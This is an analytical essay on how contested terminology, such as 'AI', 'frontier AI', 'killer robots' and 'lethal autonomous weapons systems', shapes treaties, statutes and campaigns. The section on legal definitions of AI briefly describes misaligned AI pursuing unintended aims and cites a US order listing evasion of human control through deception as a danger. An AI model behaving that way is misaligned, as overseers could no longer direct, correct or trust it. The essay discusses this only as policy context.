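# How contested terminology shapes which AI risks regulators address

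## What a name can change in AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the laws, treaties, standards and public programmes through which governments try to steer computer systems that recognise faces, write text, rank job applicants or select military targets. People who work on it disagree about how dangerous these systems are, what to do about them and what to call them. Opponents of weapons that pick their own targets call them "killer robots", while diplomats in Geneva call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The European Union regulates "general-purpose AI models", and the British government centred a 2023 summit on "frontier AI". Maas's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), a review of this vocabulary, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone.

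Some of these quarrels are about taste. Others settle which machines a law reaches, or whether a ministry treats a danger as real.

### Three jobs for one word

A word in AI policy can serve as a campaign label, a negotiating term or a legal definition. A campaign label wins attention and allies. A negotiating term gives parties with different aims wording they can all sign. A legal definition sets which systems, actors and harms a rule covers. A quality that makes a word good for one of these uses often makes it bad for another. Vividness helps campaigners and looseness helps diplomats, but neither quality is much use to a court.

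The treaty against cluster munitions shows how a label can lead to law. These weapons scatter small explosives over a wide area, many of which lie there for years until a farmer or a child touches one. The public knew them as "cluster bombs", a vivid but slightly wrong label, because missiles and artillery are just as likely as aircraft to deliver the small explosives, as Riordan points out in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2014), a legal note for the United Nations.

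In February 2007, 46 states committed in Oslo to complete a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". According to Borrie's history of the negotiations, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), delegations that wanted a total ban disliked the wording and asked what acceptable harm would be. But the phrase left open which weapons would be banned, so it could accommodate both governments that wanted to eliminate all cluster munitions and those that hoped to keep models they believed reliable.

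States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Article 2 covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Britain copied the article into its own law in 2010 under the heading *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc*. The definition excludes munitions that dispense flares or smoke, those that work by electrical effects, and a narrow class of weapons against armoured vehicles. According to Riordan's summary, weapons in that class must carry fewer than ten submunitions of more than 4 kilograms each, with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Nothing in the article requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and an inspector could apply most of it with scales and the weapon's specifications.

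### Four routes from a name to a policy

The name given to an issue could affect which forum takes it up, who joins the coalition behind it, what the eventual rule covers, and whether officials take the concern seriously.

The cluster munitions case is good but imperfect evidence that a name can affect the choice of forum. Diplomats had been discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of that discussion concerned failure rates, the share of submunitions that do not explode on landing. Borrie credits the later breakthrough partly to a "reframing of disarmament as humanitarian action", which gave weight to the testimony of deminers, the Red Cross and survivors and judged the weapon by its casualties. But Norway and its partners also went outside the CCW because China, India, Pakistan and Russia saw no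 need for new rules and could block them there. The reframing did not remove that veto, but it gave willing states a reason to meet elsewhere.

People who build coalitions on AI openly choose their words to suit their audience. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about extreme risks from AI, advises them on how listeners may react to different terms. "Superintelligence" strikes many listeners as science fiction. Some people in AI ethics hear "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) as marketing hype from developers. "Frontier AI" may make a speaker seem friendlier to industry, because AI companies have adopted the term. Such advice shows that practitioners believe names matter, but not whether they are right.

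The effect on coverage is the easiest to see, because courts and agencies have to apply a rule's words as written. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose wording serves as a proxy for a goal but then diverges from it. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit"; the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear warheads through space without technically orbiting. The treaty's wording was under-inclusive because it missed something the rule was meant to stop. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary machines got faster. A fixed threshold becomes over-inclusive as computers improve, because it covers machines that nobody set out to control.

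How seriously people take a concern is harder to observe. Maas notes that a technology's reputation as speculative can delay action on it, even if the reputation is wrong. In the same review, Maas also gives a reason to keep using futuristic terms. If a laboratory says it is building AGI, the public needs a name for that goal to discuss it and hold the laboratory to account.

### Framing and deliberate ambiguity

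Any description of a problem emphasizes some of its features and leaves others in the background. Scholars of communication and politics study the influence of such descriptions as "framing". In Robert Entman's widely used 1993 account, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. The term "killer robot" does most of these things. Drier terms also frame, and Maas observes that even an apparently neutral definition of AI picks out one feature of the technology as the relevant one. Survey experiments can test whether a frame changes people's opinions, but it is much harder to show that a frame changed what a government did.

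Writers on diplomacy explain loose wording differently, as a deliberate choice. Negotiators who cannot agree on substance sometimes agree on a text that each side can read its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, whose English text calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" without saying whether that means all of them. Such wording makes agreement possible now but leads to a dispute later. The ambiguity in "unacceptable harm" had to be resolved soon, because the declaration that contained the term also promised a finished treaty in under two years, and a ban on a weapon has to define the weapon. Without such a deadline, parties can keep endorsing a term for a long time while disagreeing about what it covers.

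### How laws define "artificial intelligence"

"AI" is a contested term. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) asked whether researchers and policymakers mean the same thing by it. They ran two surveys of AI researchers, with 98 and 86 respondents, and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-profit bodies. They sorted definitions into those that compare machines with humans and those that describe systems reasoning or acting well by some formal standard. In the second survey, 65 per cent of researchers preferred an example of the latter. In the policy documents, 57 per cent of definitions emphasised the comparison with humans, and 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

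Four in five researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, but earlier work by members of the same team had found municipal employees who did not class them that way. Krafft and colleagues suggested that officials who picture humanlike machines may regulate future technology and overlook the cameras already on the street. This is conjecture, because the study compared definitions and did not examine how regulators used them.

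Legislators chose a functional definition of AI. Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition adopted in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and the US Congress soon enacted nearly the same words. Under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, AI means a machine-based system that can pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings. Under the same definition, such systems perceive their environments, abstract what they perceive into models, and use the models to formulate options.

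Much ordinary software fits that description. Such breadth does little damage in a chapter that mainly organises federal research, but others have borrowed the definition. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used it for a much wider set of instructions to agencies. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has called everything the definition covers "Super Intelligence".

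The statute uses the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives", which Krafft and colleagues liked because it made clear that the goals belong to people and not to the machine. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not explicitly program the objectives of a large language model. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback. The OECD's companion explanation, *What is AI?*, says that in such cases the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

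That comes close to describing misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A severe case could end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. Read very literally, a law confined to human-defined objectives would fail to cover a misaligned system's unintended aims. A court would probably avoid that result, because the US statute's definition depends only on what a system *can* do for human objectives, and a misaligned model can still serve many of them. The Biden order did not depend on that reading, because its separate definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included the evasion of human control through deception among the dangers it listed, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

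Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's revised wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements and use one of them, the capacity to infer how to generate outputs, to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Under the guidelines, a spam filter trained on labelled emails is AI, but a standard spreadsheet, a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature, and a chess program that looks ahead with the classic minimax method are not. Excluding the chess program is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' own list of AI techniques, which includes "search and optimisation methods". The OECD, working from nearly identical wording, uses IBM's Deep Blue, a chess machine that won by searching ahead on a huge scale, to illustrate symbolic AI, so two authorities can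 evidently share a definition and disagree about a textbook case. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A more troubling case is a benefits office that uses a tool to flag claims for possible fraud. The tool is AI under the Act if the office trains it on past claims, but probably not if it is a points table that officials write by hand, because the Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. Either tool could show algorithmic bias, meaning that its outputs are systematically unfair to some group, and a wrongly flagged claimant has the same grievance whichever tool the office used.

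Article 3(1) defines AI systems broadly, but the European Commission expects the vast majority of them to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties attach to narrower categories such as prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The wording of those categories usually does more than Article 3(1) to determine who must do what.

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, two US advocacy groups, argue that the word "AI" does harm while a bill is still being debated. When chatbots, rent-setting software and licence plate readers all go by that name, they say, every narrow proposal becomes a debate about technological progress itself, and companies that want no rules benefit from the confusion. If they are right, a bill could fail because of the name before anyone reads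 its definitions. The claim is plausible, but they do not compare bills that used the word with bills that avoided it.

### The rival explanation and a test

Names may have very little effect on policy. On this rival view, states and firms decide what they want and then pick words to suit. A government ahead in some weapon prefers a narrow definition of it, and a company prefers the term that puts duties on its competitors. Vocabulary changes because their interests have already changed.

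This hypothesis has considerable support. Riordan reports that most of the early parties to the cluster munitions convention had no such weapons to give up. The United States refused to attend the Dublin conference but still influenced the text through its allies, who insisted on what became Article 21, which lets parties fight alongside states that keep the weapon. Institutions also have interests in terminology. When the OECD explained its new definition of AI, it mentioned that wider alignment with the definition would reinforce its own position in international AI governance.

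A fair test of a name's effect is to compare what a rule or proposal covered before and after the wording changed, and then ask whether the parties' interests alone would have produced the same difference. If so, the new name reflected those interests and did not cause the difference.

By this test, the humanitarian language around cluster munitions probably had some effect. Before Dublin, Britain and other owners had defended the M-85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, as a reliable weapon that a treaty could spare. The final definition ignores reliability rates. It banned the M-85 along with Swedish and Spanish weapons that, by Borrie's account, some participants had thought would never be banned. Interests alone do not easily explain why owners gave up weapons they had wanted to keep. But the evidence had changed along with the language. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance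 teams kept finding unexploded M-85s that should have destroyed themselves. Talk of harm to civilians made those finds hard to dismiss, though without them it might have led back to a debate about failure rates. By contrast, interests alone seem to explain Article 21.

The most noticeable addition in the OECD's 2023 revision of its definition of an AI system was "content", which made clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images. This did not change the scope, because the OECD itself described content as technically a subset of the predictions, recommendations and decisions already listed. Removing "human-defined" from the description of objectives may have changed the scope slightly, for systems whose objectives nobody chose.

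The test works best when there are texts from before and after the wording changed, such as versions of a statute or treaty draft. Effects on forum, coalition or standing seldom leave this kind of record, so the evidence for them is mostly the order of events and the participants' own accounts. The test should also count only interests that a state had shown before the wording changed, because an analyst who can assign any interest after the fact can explain every outcome.

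## The name "killer robots" and the coalition behind it

The people who popularised the phrase "killer robots" discussed it in meetings, explained it to reporters and answered its critics, often on the record, so its effects are easier to trace than those of most names.

### Choosing the name

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, began warning newspaper readers about autonomous weapons in 2007. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). He later compared the experience to shouting down a wind tunnel. When ICRAC asked disarmament groups for help, they declined. The political scientist Charli Carpenter explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that these groups expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction, or to accuse them of stirring up fears from Hollywood films.

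In October 2012 Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that had co-founded the campaign against landmines, invited a dozen activists to a meeting where they agreed to create a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The following month Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report used "killer robots" in its title, but its subject was "fully autonomous weapons", which would choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. It also argued that the law would be less able to deter abuses because it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable, and it asked governments to ban the weapons pre-emptively.

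In Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014), Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign until 2021, called the title "shameless campaigning and advocacy" meant to provoke and get attention. Wittes (2013), in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots*, reprinted an email appeal about a robot that might not recognise a child's toy gun. Tom Malinowski, Wareham's colleague at Human Rights Watch, then defended the language more fully. He conceded that it was over-simplified, but argued that nobody signs a petition full of qualifications and that campaigners sometimes have to establish a red line before a more careful discussion can begin. The lawyer Greg McNeal, quoted in Wittes (2013), *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"*, replied that the simplification was not confined to fundraising, noting that the organisation's own experts used the phrase "killer robots"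 throughout their analysis.

About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013, the day before the campaign's public launch. Wareham (2013) records in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* that most people in the communications workshop were comfortable with the name, which they found powerful and confrontational, and preferred "stop" to "ban". The name also helped because the campaign had no photographs of the weapon it opposed, and people could already picture one from science fiction.

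The same campaigners put off deciding what a killer robot was. They asked whether the term covered policing, non-lethal force, or the naval systems that already shoot down incoming missiles with little human input. Participants in the legal workshop thought it was too early for a definition, since treaty negotiators usually settle those last. A year later Clearpath Robotics, which had military clients and had endorsed the cause, was using "killer robot" for a machine that could decide to use *lethal* force, while Human Rights Watch included any robot that could choose to use force against a person. Wareham told Nextgov that there had been "a push away from" a single definition. The campaign label was therefore also a negotiating term inside the coalition, and groups could join without agreeing on exactly what they wanted to stop.

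### From human rights to disarmament

UN officials and diplomats used drier words from the start. Christof Heyns, a law professor serving as a UN special rapporteur, presented his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. It used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" for weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it asked every state to adopt a national moratorium on them.

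About two dozen states responded in the debate. None questioned why the Council was discussing the subject, according to Wareham (2013) in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Pakistan supported a ban, and Britain was the only state to openly oppose one. Brazil and France suggested moving the discussion to the CCW.

Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, also urged states to take up Heyns's work in the General Assembly's disarmament committee rather than its human rights committee, as she recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Sixteen countries then told the disarmament committee that they favoured talks under the CCW. The Assembly decides by majority, while the CCW decides by consensus, and Kane thought this difference clearly mattered to governments.

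In November 2013 France, which was chairing the CCW's annual meeting, proposed talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). States adopted the mandate four days later (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, 2013), and LAWS became the official term. The campaign supported the mandate, though Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* kept some distance from the term, writing of "what they refer to as" lethal autonomous weapons systems. Other critics complained that the acronym made the weapons sound lawful.

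The move narrowed the subject. In July 2014 the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a member of the campaign, observed in *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) that much of the debate had been about armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (2018) that CCW delegates no longer treated human rights as relevant, which left no obvious forum for discussing autonomous weapons in policing or at borders.

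The choice of forum explains the narrower discussion better than the new name, which was probably not responsible. Heyns had used an equally dry term in the Human Rights Council, where the discussion was much broader. The CCW deals with weapons used in war, and states that wanted a veto had good reason to prefer it whatever anyone called the machines. Campaigners also had a reason to accept it, because in 1995 the CCW had banned blinding lasers before armies fielded them. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on that ban, presented it at the London meeting as the model for a pre-emptive treaty.

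### What the label won

The name helped most clearly with the press. Carpenter, who talked to many of the campaigners, writes in Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that the label was "always more about engaging the media" and seems to have worked. Even there, the name deserves only part of the credit, because journalists were already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* references for military robots in 2007, years before the campaign existed.

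The evidence on scientists is weaker. In July 2015, nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers and more than 22,000 others signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. The letter's title used the phrase "autonomous weapons". Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, was not formally part of the campaign. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who signed the letter, describes the newspaper coverage that followed as full of "endless screen shots" from *Terminator 3*.

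Wareham's *Passing the Baton* counted 172 member organisations in the coalition in 2021, and Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* reported more than 270 by 2025. ICRAC offers a rough comparison for judging how much of that growth is due to the name. It had a sober name, made similar arguments and got little response from governments between 2009 and 2012. Things moved quickly once Human Rights Watch took up the issue under a livelier name. But Human Rights Watch also brought staff, diplomatic contacts and a reputation that led other groups to follow it, and the effects of these can't be separated from the effect of the name based on the sequence of events.

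Governments also seemed ready to talk. Wareham recalls that pundits derided the campaign's name at once, while officials and serving officers asked where the campaign had been. In 2010, Heyns's predecessor had called for urgent attention to robotic weapons, and the US Defense Department issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons shortly after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The issue would probably have reached the UN under a duller name, though perhaps later and with less press coverage. The label may also have made the weapons more awkward to defend; Wareham said that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot".

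The link to landmines and cluster munitions came mainly through people who had worked on those bans. Jody Williams, who had led the landmine campaign, told the London meeting that the campaign had held its first conference in the same city twenty years earlier. Goose and Wareham had worked on both treaties. They brought a theory of how a ban works when powerful states refuse to sign it. In this theory, the treaty stigmatises the weapon, and the stigma changes behaviour even among states outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the earlier bans with this effect. If the theory is right, a repugnant name helps a ban work by adding to the stigma.

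### Why the landmine model fits badly

In 2020, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, compared the campaign with the efforts behind the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They concluded that it was following those earlier efforts too closely.

Mines and lasers each cause a characteristic injury. Field hospitals supplied figures on mine casualties, photographs showed the victims, and campaigners could sum up the problem as "mines maim civilians." Few people had seen a laser injury, but everyone could imagine going blind. Autonomous weapons have no characteristic injury, because a drone that picks its own target does the same damage as one with a distant pilot. In 2020 there were also no known victims to photograph.

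The stigma also has no obvious target. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, to varying degrees and for only some tasks. Someone looking at a weapon may be unable to tell whether a person is controlling it. Rosert and Sauer think it was a mistake to present autonomous weapons as a category like mines, because there is no clear line between the bad ones and everything else.

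Campaigners had argued successfully that mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and they made the same legal argument about autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer object that better sensors and software could undermine it. They would rest the case on human dignity instead, because the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill does not depend on how well the machine aims. They would also replace the call for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and they note that the campaign had begun to move in that direction in 2019.

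They opposed following the landmine and cluster munition campaigns out of the CCW. Canada had led the breakaway talks on mines and Norway those on cluster munitions, but no comparable state had offered to lead talks on autonomous weapons, and only 30 states supported a ban. They suggested pressing the CCW to vote by majority, since it decides by consensus out of tradition and the convention does not strictly require it. This seems optimistic, because Kane had predicted in 2018 that opponents of a treaty would refuse to move the issue to the General Assembly, where they would lose their veto. They would have the same reason to refuse majority voting in the CCW.

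Two successful bans cannot show which factors were decisive, and Rosert and Sauer do not claim to rank them. The laser case suggests that a dramatic public campaign is not essential. The Red Cross worked mostly by persuading officials at expert meetings, and the ban became possible when the United States went from opposing it to supporting it.

### The science-fiction objection

Rosert and Sauer call the term "killer robots" a "double-edged sword". It conveys a threat in two words, but it also makes the weapons sound imaginary, which lets opponents of a treaty describe the talks as speculation. A similar problem arose in the 1970s, when diplomats first discussed blinding lasers under the heading of future weapons, and napalm seemed more urgent.

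At the CCW's first formal talks in November 2017, Israel cited the "futuristic nature" of the weapons as a reason to go slowly, Britain and the United States said it was too early for a ban, and France and Germany called prohibition premature because the weapons did not yet exist. *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017) reported that the chair felt obliged to tell reporters that "Robots are not taking over the world". Kane, who favoured new rules, regretted the term "killer robots" because it gave useful robots a bad name.

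Condemning a weapon is easy when nobody has it. Kane noted that at the 2015 meeting no state said it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and several said they had no plans ever to acquire them. In early April 2018 the campaign listed 22 supporters of a ban. None of the six countries it named as having advanced programmes (the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and Britain) was among them. China joined later that month, but only for a ban on *use*, which would leave it free to develop the weapons. The Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air and picks its own target, was already in service. A government could sincerely denounce killer robots and keep its Harpies if its definition of the term excluded them.

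Campaigners replied that the science-fiction imagery predated them and would not have gone away if they had ignored it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told Carpenter that it was better to adopt the insult as a defence, address the films at the outset and then turn to real weapons. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* quotes Sharkey explaining that these were computer-directed weapons, not self-willed Terminators. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In meetings with officials, campaigners spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Carpenter, who attended the first Geneva talks in May 2014, reports that the speakers who brought up science fiction there were defenders of the weapons. Carpenter's survey of 1,000 Americans found that opposition barely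 changed with the wording.

These replies answer the charge of scaremongering better than the charge of futurism, though the label is only part of the reason. Human Rights Watch called fully autonomous weapons "future weapons" in 2012, and any demand for a *pre-emptive* ban implies that the weapons are not here yet. Goose told the London meeting that this was a disadvantage but also a big advantage, because no government had yet committed itself to the weapons. States made their "premature" argument even when the weapons went by the sober term LAWS. The laser protocol was a better answer to that argument, because it had banned a weapon before it was in general use.

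### "Digital dehumanisation"

The coalition has since found another way to present the problem as a current one. By early 2021 Stop Killer Robots (2021) was describing autonomous killing as the "ultimate manifestation of digital dehumanisation". Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) defines it as "a process in which human beings are reduced to data points", which are then used as the basis for decisions or actions that harm them.

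On this account, autonomous weapons belong to a family of systems already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) starts with software that refuses people loans because of their race, gender or age, then turns to people wrongly flagged for welfare fraud or wrongly arrested after facial recognition, and places weapons at the severe end of the same scale. On its website, the campaign asks "What makes killer robots racist?" and answers that the weapons would rely on biased technologies and harm marginalised groups most. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy's *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar case about gender and sexuality, warning that without a person to counter the bias in real time, the risk of wrongful death is high.

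Algorithmic bias thus became an argument for a weapons treaty. The new language addresses the complaint about science fiction, since people have already lost benefits or been arrested because of faulty software. It also brings policing and border control, which had been neglected in Geneva, back into the discussion. And it is close to the argument from dignity that Rosert and Sauer had recommended.

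Supporters of these weapons can answer the objection to biased targeting by saying that engineers will reduce the bias, or that human soldiers are biased too. The objection to treating people as data is stronger because it applies even to a system that never makes a mistake, and the campaign's demands follow it more closely. In 2013 the campaign asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2021 it wanted a treaty that would prohibit all systems that use sensors to target people, however accurate, and require meaningful human control. The campaign's vocabulary changed at about the same time as its demands, so it is hard to tell which change led to the other.

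A wider frame can also divide a coalition. In its 2025 submission to the UN, WILPF lists gender and racial bias among its reasons for opposing *all* military use of AI, which goes much further than the treaty the campaign is seeking. The campaign has kept its name, shortened to Stop Killer Robots, so its statements now combine a phrase from films with one from the literature on algorithmic harm.

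Campaigners have not overcome the veto in the CCW with either phrase. In October 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that a minority of states, including Russia and India, were still blocking proposals to negotiate a treaty there. In evidence to the House of Lords, Sharkey called the campaign's ten years at the UN "very depressing".

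## How "autonomous weapon" is defined and what a treaty would cover

Diplomats began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva in 2014 without an agreed definition. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) counted 12 official definitions. Some cover guns that navies have used since 1980, while others describe machines that nobody had yet built. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still found no definition that everyone accepted.

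### Five definitions

Under the January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and "engage" (attack) them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The directive classifies weapons that attack only targets a person has already picked as "semi-autonomous."

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares this definition with that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the two are nearly identical. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as weapon systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC wants a binding treaty and the United States opposes one, so a shared definition evidently does not produce agreement on policy.

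Britain used to apply a far more demanding test. As late as 2018, it required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. A House of Lords committee called Britain "out of step" with its allies, whose definitions depended on whether a human intervened rather than on what the machine understood. Britain then moved closer to its allies, co-sponsoring papers in Geneva in 2022 and 2023 with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea that described the weapons by their functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

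China's 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics of an autonomous weapon. It is lethal, works without human intervention or control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five, and possibly more, because the paper did not present the list as complete. In 2011 the People's Liberation Army had used a much wider definition, which covered any weapon that uses AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets".

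The Geneva talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the CCW. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report that characterizes LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. This wording is the closest the CCW's members have come to a common definition, but it is not binding.

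### Three test cases

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and more than twenty other states use to protect ships. Once switched on, it needs no operator input to detect incoming missiles and aircraft, assess the threat, fire and check whether it has hit. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to an area its operators have chosen and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile ones and attacks the source of any match without further human confirmation. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses software to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, and passes the results to human analysts.

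| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Britain's former wording (2018) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's position paper (2018) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ICRC | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Geneva text (September 2026) | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered by itself |

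Most of these answers come from applying the words as written, and governments might dispute some of them. Britain gave its own answer on Phalanx, telling the Geneva group in 2018 that such a system can detect a target from parameters a person has set but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Under the 2026 Geneva text, Phalanx probably qualifies because it can shoot down crewed aircraft. An interceptor that could hit only unmanned missiles would be harder to classify.

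A treaty could cover Phalanx without banning it, by letting navies keep it under certain conditions. Governments that expect any weapon covered by the definition to be banned have an understandable reason to prefer a narrow definition, since few people object to a ship using Phalanx to defend itself against a missile. Norway dealt with this in 2017 by setting aside weapons already in service that are highly automatic but operate within tight limits of space and time.

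### Definitions that leave out every existing weapon

Neither Britain's former wording nor China's covers any of the three cases. The Harpy cannot understand intent, and it attacks only signals that match its library, so it is neither indiscriminate nor capable of learning. France went further in 2016, saying that LAWS "do not currently exist" and defining them as having no link of any kind with the military chain of command.

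Taddeo and Blanchard argue that such definitions undermine any promise that relies on them. Britain said it had no plans to develop or acquire the weapons it had defined. Article 36, a British disarmament group, replied that this statement could sound progressive "without actually applying any constraint" on building increasingly autonomous weapons. China's support for a ban on use has the same weakness. And because China's definition requires the weapon to kill regardless of the target, the ban would mostly repeat the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

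Taddeo and Blanchard accept that looking ahead can help regulators keep up with technology. But engineers could build a very dangerous weapon that doesn't meet the British test. Taddeo and Blanchard also thought machines were very unlikely ever to understand intent. That forecast looks doubtful now that AI agents carry out loosely worded instructions for hours, so the old British wording might eventually cover some weapons, though it still wouldn't cover the Harpy.

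China's case fits the view that states choose definitions to suit their interests. Its army had a workable definition in 2011 that would have covered the Harpy, but its diplomats offered a much narrower one when states were discussing a ban. The two texts had different purposes, which may explain part of the difference.

### "Lethal", "select", "engage" and "fully"

The word "lethal" has been in the name of the talks since 2013, but neither the US directive's definition nor the ICRC's includes it. Whether a weapon kills depends partly on how people use it. A Harpy that destroys a radar could kill the radar's crew, but it kills nobody if the radar is unattended.

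In May 2025 the Geneva draft defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person, and that September the chair deleted the definition as unnecessary. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a clause under which a weapon still counted as a LAWS if someone could use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The September 2026 wording includes loss of life in the definition of a LAWS. The Harpy still qualifies because the test is what a weapon can do, but a state could argue that a system designed only to disable vehicles does not.

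Negotiators rewrote "select" more often. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to search a valley for a certain type of enemy vehicle, and it finds and destroys one. The operator chose the type of vehicle, but the weapon chose which one to destroy. Sari, a professor of international law, shows that states have never agreed whether "selecting a target" means one of these choices or both.

They also disagreed over whether identifying a target is a separate step, and whether a weapon must perform every step itself to count. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target, so any one of the three was enough. A November 2024 draft required a system to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The May 2025 draft shortened this to "select and engage", but by December the text required all three steps. Supporters of the shorter version said it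 left fewer loopholes, because a state could avoid the three-step definition by assigning one step to a person. Others feared that the shorter version would cover weapons that nobody meant to discuss.

The later drafts partly closed that loophole by still counting a weapon even if a person had set the characteristics of its targets. But the June 2026 draft would exclude a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". The exception makes sense for a missile fired at one known radar. But "group" is vaguer, and a commander who orders an attack on all the tanks in a valley might claim to have determined the group.

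"Engage" has been much less contested. Everyone in the talks takes it to mean using force against a target, so the definitions leave out software that only makes recommendations.

Campaigners and journalists often refer to "fully autonomous weapons", but the word "fully" doesn't appear in the definitions in the US directive, the ICRC's position or the Geneva text. Campaigners usually mean that no person intervenes between activation and firing, which is true of the Harpy. Germany's 2020 definition was much narrower, requiring that the weapon "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about its use. Sari's analysis suggests that no realistic weapon would meet that definition, because people write the profile a weapon uses to identify targets.

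### Meaningful human control or human judgement

Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. The phrase sets a standard for how people use weapons. The US directive has a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

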